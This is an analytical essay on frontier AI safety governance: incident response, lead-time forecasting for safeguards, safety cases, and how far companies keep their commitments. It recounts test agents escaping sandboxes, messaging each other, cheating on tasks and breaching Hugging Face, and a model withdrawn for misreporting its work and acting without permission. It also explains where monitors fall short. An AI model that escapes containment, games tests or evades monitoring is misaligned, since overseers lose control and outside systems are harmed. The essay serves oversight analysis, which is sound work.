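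Companies have little reason to solve this problem alone, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments Mengesha cites, players had to contribute enough money to prevent a shared disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the danger point was, even though they understood the stakes.

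Reporting after an accident is also patchy. According to Ziosi and colleagues, mandatory reporting of AI incidents exists mainly in the EU, there is no shared definition of an incident, and only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to a visible response.

A company may have a response plan that isn't in its published framework, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. Mengesha's evidence comes from published policies and research, so it better supports the claim that developers lack a shared plan than the claim that they have none. No response plan would help after human extinction. Mengesha accepts that prevention matters most for existential risk, but proposes a public registry of response plans because some failures will get through, and a quick response can keep a small failure from becoming a large one.

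### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work on isolated virtual computers, without contact with the internet or with agents on other tasks. Instead, they got around the isolation, exchanged messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the tests. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

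The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face without improving their scores.

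The company had left most of its usual safeguards off:

| Safeguard | Used in these tests? | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computers | Yes | The agents got out through previously unknown flaws |
| ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software | No | They can make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer |
| Automatic review of the agents' actions | No | It would have flagged many dangerous actions |
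| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | No | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what the models could do. This is a good reason to remove instructions that discourage attacks, since a model that follows them might score low even if it could carry out the attacks. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a human needn't affect the score. OpenAI already had the technology, since it monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of its coding agents.

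OpenAI calculated all the figures in the table after the event. The estimate of a day's warning assumes the monitoring system that OpenAI was using in late August. By then the company had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the July version might have done worse.

### Whether a different protocol would have caught it

Part of the failure was poor execution. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The breach followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company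 failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI agrees that some of them should have led to an earlier response. The company could have responded earlier without a new threshold or forecast, by passing on what the team had seen and keeping the tests off until staff understood it.

The rules also had gaps. They let OpenAI run these tests without monitoring the models' reasoning. After the breach, the company wrote clearer rules on when staff must raise an alarm and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old ones were unclear. A threshold for public release would not have helped, because OpenAI was not going to release the research model.

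Testing the model earlier would not have been enough either, because the test itself was the dangerous activity. An earlier test with the same safeguards might only have caused the breach sooner. Checking the model's behaviour during training would have been more useful. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and forbidden communication both became more common as the run went on.

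The danger was only partly new. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems may reward hack, meaning they get a high score in a way their developers did not intend. Cooperation between agents with separate tasks was less familiar, though Kasirzadeh had warned in 2024 about models that are dangerous only in combination. A list of known harms could have covered most of what happened if OpenAI had applied it to internal tests.

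Mengesha's shared response plans would have come too late to prevent the breach, but they might have shortened the incident. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, and in the meantime the agents gained control of one of its research clusters. If the announcement had prompted every developer to check its recent tests, OpenAI might have stopped the agents a few days sooner.

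OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report therefore can't show how well the company handled the warnings in May and June, which is the most important question, and outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account.

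On that account, either better execution or a better protocol could have stopped the breach. The case for better execution is somewhat stronger, because staff saw the warning signs, whereas the benefit of monitoring is an estimate made with hindsight. But a protocol is weak if it works only when busy people realise that an odd observation matters. Better-behaved models would have helped too, and CyberScoop's article *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

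OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in every test where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule is a reaction to a known failure, but the monitoring could also catch other kinds of failure. It will work only while models reason in words that a monitor can read, and Collman and colleagues expect that the most capable models will probably stop doing so.

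## Writing a safety protocol that looks ahead

OpenAI wrote the monitoring rule that might have caught the Hugging Face breach only after the breach had happened. To write such a rule in time, a company or regulator has to work out which danger comes next and how long the protection against it takes to build. There are seven steps:

1. Forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive.
2. Pick an indicator that gives early warning of it.
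3. Set a margin for abilities that the tests miss.
4. Estimate how long each safeguard takes to build.
5. Fix the trigger, meaning the reading at which somebody has to act.
6. Require a safety case before training or internal deployment.
7. Plan the response in case the safeguards fail.

A hypothetical company has decided that agents able to finish 48-hour tasks on their own could do serious damage before anyone noticed. By the time agents can do this, the company wants to have a system that checks every action an agent takes and can stop the agent. Its engineers think the system will take nine months to build.

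### Forecasting when the capability will arrive

The simplest forecast extends a measured trend, such as the growth of METR's time horizon, which counts a task as within reach if a model completes it half the time. If the horizon is now H hours and doubles every d months, it will reach 48 hours in

d × log₂(48 / H) months.

Starting from 6 hours, that takes three doublings. Estimates of the doubling time d differ. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, and METR's November update gives 3.6 months. Three doublings could therefore take about nine months to a year.

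Anyone can repeat this calculation and compare it with the next model's results, which is a big advantage over asking experts for a date. But trends can change, and this one is based mostly on well-specified tasks. It is also little help in predicting abilities that appear suddenly. Bengio and colleagues list predicting capabilities before training as an unsolved problem, and note that people often discover new abilities only after a model's release. The company should therefore forecast a range of dates and plan for the early end of it.

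Forecasts also let a company choose precautions for a model before it exists. A 2025 meeting on risk tiers, organised by an AI governance group at Oxford, concluded that companies should sort a model into a tier before pretraining, the first long stage of training, based on its estimated capabilities, and then repeat the assessment until after deployment (AIGI, 2025). The repetition matters as much as the forecast, because if the first estimate is too low, the model starts training with too little protection.

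### Picking an indicator

The company needs something it can measure often, and before there is direct evidence that agents do damage over 48 hours. One option is to start with tests that need few resources and run more demanding ones only when the first results give a reason to. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier. It has a general capability threshold and several "pre-hazard" thresholds that come before the thresholds for hazardous abilities.

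Every indicator works only within a certain range. In May 2026, METR warned on its time horizon page that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November it was publishing estimates of about a working week, but any set of tasks eventually becomes too easy to measure more capable models. With the May 2026 tasks, the invented company could have used a trigger at 10 hours, but it could not have told whether a model had reached 48 hours.

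OpenAI prefers a different indicator. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

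(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave two successive pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely options.

Developers can calculate perplexity at any point in training, and it doesn't run out of hard tasks as a benchmark does. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The failure to reflect improvements from reasoning is the most serious of these problems for safety, because a company could make a model much better at long tasks by teaching it to reason for longer, and its perplexity might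 hardly change.

Perplexity also doesn't show which kinds of danger a model poses. A model that predicts text extremely well may be good or bad at biology. Perplexity could therefore be used to trigger more specific tests, but it would be a poor reason to conclude that a model is safe.

### Setting a margin

Because tests can miss some of a model's abilities, Bengio and colleagues want large safety margins for any decision that depends on the model staying below a limit. Better tests would allow smaller margins.

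The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a useful list of what the margin should cover. Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind it, and companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to allow for three kinds of error:

- The model may improve after the assessment.
- The testers may have failed to bring out everything it can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
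- Somebody, possibly the model, may get around the safeguards.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no number. A company could derive one from its own history by comparing its first measurement of each past model with the best performance anyone later got from that model. If the true horizon turned out to be as much as 1.5 times the first measurement, 1.5 is a reasonable margin for the next model. A company with few past models, or with tests that have changed completely, has less evidence for choosing a margin.

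How success is defined also affects the margin. At the 50% success rate that METR uses, an attacker who makes three independent attempts at a task has a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

A model's attempts at a task are rarely independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. But a 50% success rate can still understate the danger when one success is enough to cause harm.

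OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In August 2026 it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra models with tools because the models might have critical cyberattack abilities. This is a sound way to handle doubt, but it works less well as tests become easier for models. Once no test can rule out dangerous capabilities, every new model counts as dangerous and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models.

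### Working out the lead time

Lead time is the time between a warning sign and the date by which a protection must work. Suppose first that the tests are accurate and the company runs them constantly. To have the monitoring system ready at 48 hours, it must start when the horizon reaches

48 / 2^(9/d) hours.

With a doubling time of four months this is about 10 hours, and with 89 days it is about 6 hours.

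Real companies test at intervals and make mistakes, so the full formula also needs the time between tests, t, and the margin, m:

48 / (m × 2^((9 + t)/d)) hours.

| What the company allows for | Start if horizons double every four months | Start if they double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months of building | 10 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Also three months between tests | 6 hours | 2.8 hours |
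| Also a true horizon 1.5 times the measured one | 4 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Also a three-month overrun | 2.4 hours | 55 minutes |

The estimate of how long safeguards take to build deserves as much scrutiny as the capability forecast, and it is often less reliable. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened the security of the environments in which it trains and tests models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for their environments to meet the new standard. OpenAI had to stop work because the safeguards weren't ready when the capability arrived, which a lead-time calculation is supposed to prevent.

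Starting too early usually does less harm than starting too late. If the invented company starts at 10 hours because it expects four-month doublings, and horizons actually double every 89 days, they will reach 48 hours after about 6.6 months. The monitoring system will be 2.4 months late, and by the time it works the horizon will be around 85 hours. Until then, the company will have to choose between running dangerous agents without the system and pausing for more than two months. If the company starts at 6 hours and growth turns out to be slower, the system will be ready three months early, and the company will have spent some money on salaries and perhaps wasted some work.

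The argument for starting early gets weaker the earlier the trigger is set, though. At a horizon of one or two hours, engineers would have to guess how agents that work for a week will behave, and might build the wrong thing. The company can reduce this problem by starting only the slow parts early, such as hiring and redesigning its computer systems, and leaving the details until it has better models to study.

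Shortening the building time also helps, but only up to the level the indicator can reliably measure. With four and a half months of building and four-month doublings, work could wait until the indicator reached 22 hours. METR's tasks of May 2026 could not reliably measure that level, so the company would have had to set the trigger at 16 hours or lower.

A trigger is useful only to someone who adopts it in time. If the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 and it doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach a 48-hour trigger in about a month. A company that began a nine-month project in November would finish about eight months late and would need a way to limit what its agents do in the meantime.

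### Fixing the trigger

A trigger should specify the indicator, the reading that sets it off, who takes that reading and what action follows. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes two levels in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Critical rule matters more for dangers that arise inside the company, but it applies only once a model under development has reached that level.

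Bengio and colleagues propose capability-triggered rules that would automatically impose strict requirements when AI reaches a milestone and relax them if progress slows. Such a law would suit people with different forecasts and spare parliaments from passing emergency legislation within weeks.

One main difficulty is that someone has to declare that AI has reached the milestone, and companies and outside evaluators already disagree about whether Anthropic's models have met its threshold for accelerated research. The other is lead time. If the law requires a finished safeguard at 48 hours and nothing before that, a company that hasn't prepared must stop work or break the law. Legislators might then be tempted to postpone the requirement.

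A staged law would deal with the second problem. In the example, the law could require the company to submit a plan and a budget at 6 hours, show a working prototype at 16 hours and have the finished system at 48 hours. With four-month doublings, the stages would be about six months apart. The regulator would also need the power to replace an indicator that no longer works, as long as it can't quietly weaken the requirement at the same time.

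OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is similar in spirit but consists of principles for shared standards rather than a draft law. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and at the first, they would have to show that they can monitor their models reliably. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by Pachocki, who wants developers to agree in advance on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold requires. Agreeing in advance is valuable because companies don't yet know which of them a strict rule will hurt. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

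### Who has to prove what

Bengio and colleagues want developers to have to prove that a planned training run is safe, rather than regulators having to prove that it is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, this rule would stop a run that would otherwise go ahead. They want this for three reasons. Tests can easily miss dangerous abilities, so a lack of proof of danger means little. Governments may not be able to build up the expertise to do the tests themselves fast enough. And developers know their own systems best.

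Developers know their systems best, so they also have the best opportunity to leave things out of their safety arguments. Bengio and colleagues therefore want governments to set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts and outside auditors to examine the developer's argument, run their own tests, and hold the developer liable if its claims later prove false. Liability works poorly for the worst outcomes, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction, and even a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company that owed them.

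Another objection is that nobody can prove a negative, so the rule amounts to a ban. But developers would have to show only that risk stays within a limit, not that it is zero, and this is much easier for a weak model. If a system can hide its abilities, there may not yet be a convincing way to argue that it meets the limit, and the rule would then stop the project. Supporters intend that result, though critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would consider it harmful.

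### What goes into a safety case

A developer would meet this burden with a safety case, as safety-critical industries such as aviation have long done. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to deployment in a given context, so an argument for one use doesn't automatically cover another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning a system, so a developer may have to make the argument well before release.

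A safety case starts from one main claim and breaks it down until each part rests on evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not lead to catastrophic harm. The outline below is an illustration, with some of the evidence OpenAI says it collects:

| Claim | Possible evidence | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet or other outside systems | Teams of the company's strongest models try to break out and fail | The new model finds a flaw that the older ones missed |
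| Monitors will notice if it tries | Monitors catch staged attempts and replays of past incidents | The model's written reasoning no longer reveals its plans |
| The model is unlikely to try | Tests for deception and for going beyond its instructions | The model recognises the tests and behaves well during them |
| Staff can stop the run in time | Timed drills, including at night | Nobody answers the alert, or a manager overrules the person who does |

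Each claim should say what would prove it wrong. "We take security seriously" can't be false, whereas "no agent reached an outside server in 500 attempts" can. Even a good result of that kind has limits. If a thousand agents each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of escaping, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%,

and 500 attempts would most likely reveal nothing.

Several layers of protection are less safe than they appear if one cause can defeat them all. Suppose that containment, monitoring and alignment each fail in 10% of cases. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. But a very capable model might recognise the tests, hide its reasoning and find a flaw in the network. If a model does all three in 2% of cases, the chance that every layer fails is at least 2%, which is 20 times the figure for independent failures. A safety case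 should therefore have to justify the assumption that its layers are independent.

A safety case written before training also has to include claims about a model that does not exist yet. Arguing from the previous model is risky, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026 because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Arguments about containment are safer at this stage because they depend less on how the new model behaves, though they still depend on how good it is at hacking.

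The safety case also has to expire when circumstances change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Staff use was itself a test, which is an argument for moving slowly from one stage to the next. It also means a safety case for internal deployment needs the same care as one for release.

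### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning at the frontier, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Developers would write a structured safety case before such a run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would examine the case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

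Individual vetoes are a strong feature because a majority can't outvote the one person who sees a problem. Performance reviews could help too if they reward managers for finding faults early, but reviews that mainly punish incidents give managers a reason not to report them. The people with vetoes all work for the company and suffer if a rival gets ahead, so their vetoes can't replace an outside check.

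The arguments in the safety case rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the practices behind them:

- Staff and AI agents clean up the training data so that the model doesn't get rewards for cheating.
- Developers track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
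- The automatic graders that award marks during training don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the model has less reason to disguise it.
- The company stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because new levels of capability bring new complexity. A document titled "safety case" may therefore fall well short of what the term means in those industries. Zvi thought the proposal would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but was not sure it would be enough.

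By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model has to pass a safety review before it can move from research to internal deployment and from there to the public. This fills part of the gap in the September guidelines. However, a review can be much less demanding than a safety case, because reviewers may only check results against a list, while a safety case has to explain why those results are enough.

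### Planning for failure

The response plan should be ready before the run starts, since staff will have little time to write one during an emergency. Under its current rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under the stricter September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

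An hour is a quick response for a company, but an AI agent can do a lot in that time. An immediate automatic stop would be safer, but it would make false alarms more disruptive. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, staff have ten false alarms to check each day. At 1 in 1,000, they have a thousand and will start to ignore them. One solution is to stop agents immediately for a few unmistakable events, such as a connection from a sealed network to an outside server, and let people judge the rest.

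Stopping the run may not undo the damage. Developers use models to produce training data and to grade other models, so a misaligned model can affect its successors. OpenAI therefore asks developers in its guidelines to track where a model's output went. A plan should also include the conditions for resuming work, because managers will be under pressure to restart.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after a pause that began when another agent briefly gained access to the internet. It had added safeguards and cut off internet access for frontier training. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. An outside attempt to break the new defences would be a good condition for restarting,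 although no search finds every flaw.

### What existing texts require

METR's comparison from December 2025 covers the safety frameworks of twelve companies and nine common elements. These seven bear most directly on the steps above:

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Protection of model files against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
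| Rules on when to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Most companies had thresholds and safeguards. Fewer had promised to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model's capabilities, and a safety margin depends on such testing. METR's nine elements don't include a forecast of when a model will reach a threshold or an estimate of how long a safeguard takes to build, so the comparison doesn't show how many companies had worked these out.

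The EU Code of Practice is more explicit about the future. For every risk that a company divides into tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions. At least one tier must lie above the current model, so there is always a tier to forecast. METR (2025) included such estimates in a sample framework it wrote for companies that sign the Code.

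Other provisions look ahead by fixed periods:

| Requirement in the Code | How far ahead | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate when the next risk tier will come | Until that tier | How long the safeguards take to build |
| Check that the framework suits how the company will develop and use models | 12 months | What to do if a safeguard takes longer |
| Describe plans for developing the model further, and any new safeguards | 6 months | How much detail to give |
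| Act if a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon | "Soon" | The number of months |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in twelve months and 2.8-fold in six. The six-month description would come too late for the invented company's nine-month project. The larger gap is that the company must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the tier will arrive, but the Code doesn't require it to use these to set a date for starting work. A regulator could close this gap by adding one sentence that requires such a date.

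The Code is also stricter about release than about training. Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define by measures such as time or training compute. They commit to a full assessment at least before they put the model on the market, and must then explain why its risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that. This explanation is close to a safety case, but a company could train a model and use it internally for months before having to write it.

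Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full framework, but the public may see less. OpenAI, for instance, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the published summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. If a company's estimated dates appear only in the full version, outside forecasters can't check them.

Anthropic took another approach when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Judging by their names, the roadmaps cover planned safety work and the reports cover the danger from existing models, which seems a sensible division. To be useful for judging lead time, a roadmap needs dates that outsiders can compare with a forecast. If a company promises better monitoring in nine months but its risk report suggests that models will need it in six, readers can see that the monitoring would arrive three months late.

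The same rewrite weakened the commitment to pause if a safeguard is late. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development includes Anthropic's previous policy. The new policy allows Anthropic to continue when competition is close, which is when companies are most likely to miss their lead times, although Anthropic can reasonably argue that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on.

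## Judging whether companies and governments have followed through

For about two and a half years, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause when safeguards were late, and then a single revision removed it. The text of a commitment is therefore weak evidence of what a company or government will do. The table shows several levels of stronger evidence, using an invented company that promises to test its models before staff use them.

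| Level | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|
| Promised | The chief executive says in an interview that the company will test first |
| Published | The safety framework names the tests and the people who run them |
| Carried out | The company publishes results dated before staff got access |
| Independently checked | An outside evaluator reads the logs and confirms the dates |
| Kept when costly | A model fails the tests, and staff have to do without it for a month |

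A commitment can meet the last level without meeting the one before it. For example, a company may give up a profitable release without letting anyone check its reasons. An auditor may also confirm a promise that the company can keep without giving anything up.

### What the Seoul signatories published

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks, so 60% of the 20 signatories had reached the second level. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also signed, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, still lists a full framework among the things both companies need to publish. A company may also have given the EU's AI Office a framework privately, so the lack of a published framework doesn't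 prove that none exists.

The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Only eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's count had conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute reports that four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These four include the three companies with the best overall grades in its index.

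### A study of twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which they wrote for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI. They adapted and weighted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored every company on each one, giving quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

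They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of its competitors on each criterion. If w(j) is the weight of criterion j, with all the weights adding up to 1, and best(j) is the highest score that any company got on it, this "peer ceiling" is

w(1) × best(1) + w(2) × best(2) + … + w(65) × best(65).

Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 0% on them while another scored 0% and 60%. Their totals would be 40% and 30%, but the ceiling, which averages the best score on each criterion, would be 70%. The ceiling for the real frameworks is 54%.

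| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance quickly by copying one another or older industries. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Risk analysis is harder to fix, because even a company that adopted every good idea in the industry would score only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers, and for loss of control they tended to describe research directions instead of safeguards.

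The wording of many frameworks also makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing, it has kept its word whether it pauses or not. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with a good policy that nobody follows would score higher than a careful company that writes little. They recorded whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. Their criteria follow an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Someone who rejects the comparison with nuclear power might choose different criteria. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also go out of date quickly, as with Anthropic's 34%, which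 describes a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F, which the institute averaged. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford.

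| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

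(The text of the institute's summary gives C− as the upper limit for existential safety, but no company in its table has more than a D+.)

The industry's weakest area was existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for keeping very powerful AI under control, its internal monitoring and its support for safety research. Panelists called existing efforts "entirely inadequate". They also doubted approaches that rely on reading a model's reasoning or internal workings, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

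Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, though a 2.3 would have kept it at C+. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's statement demanding that ban. Another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or ignoring its survey, neither of which shows how carefully the company handles its models. This probably doesn't explain the poor grades for existential safety, because neither indicator belongs to that area.

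This edition's evidence ended about five weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI led in risk assessment at the time because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The breach happened during one of OpenAI's own tests. The index did not treat testing as a source of danger, but it did recommend that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, giving many employees access to a model.

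Anthropic came first in both ratings, but the ratings are not fully independent because both rely heavily on what companies publish. Neither can show what a company will do when keeping a safeguard means giving up a product or a lead over competitors.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

Anthropic argues that it withdrew its unilateral pause pledge because, if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. It would still pause if it had a significant lead, but outsiders can't easily measure a lead, and Anthropic's may rarely be large enough. Anthropic and OpenAI released their latest models eight days apart in November, so either could plausibly claim to have no lead. Anthropic abandoned its published pledge without ever having shown that it would pause when doing so required a real sacrifice.

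Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later in the year.

| Case | What the company gave up | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks, and outside tests of its models' hacking skills | Its own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for products; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Its own account, *Path to Astra* |
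| OpenAI, September 2026 | Other training, tests and tool use with its most capable models, until 1 October | Its own report, which Press Trust of India covered in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | A *Wall Street Journal* report on internal tests |

The August hold on OpenAI's largest run is the table's best evidence that a company kept a commitment when doing so set back its own work. Because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyberattacks, it stopped work that did not meet its stricter controls, which is how an if-then commitment should work. But the hold came within weeks of a breach that had embarrassed the company, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have done the same without public pressure.

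The pauses were also short. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a complete stop of two weeks leaves a company behind by a factor of

2^(0.46/3.6) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9%. The August pauses covered only part of the work, so the real loss was probably smaller. A company that can afford two weeks may not be willing to wait nine months for a monitoring system.

The cancelled release is harder to interpret. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withdraw it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November, which suggests that the decision set the company back by weeks rather than by a whole generation of models.

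In all four cases, the companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's new defences in October, after training had resumed, but an audit of a pause would also have to confirm that the chips had stopped doing the paused work. The job logs and budget records described for checking a safety share would help with that too.

Companies have so far only promised to support a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the support of each depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to stop first or specified what would trigger the pause, what would end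 it or who would settle disputes.

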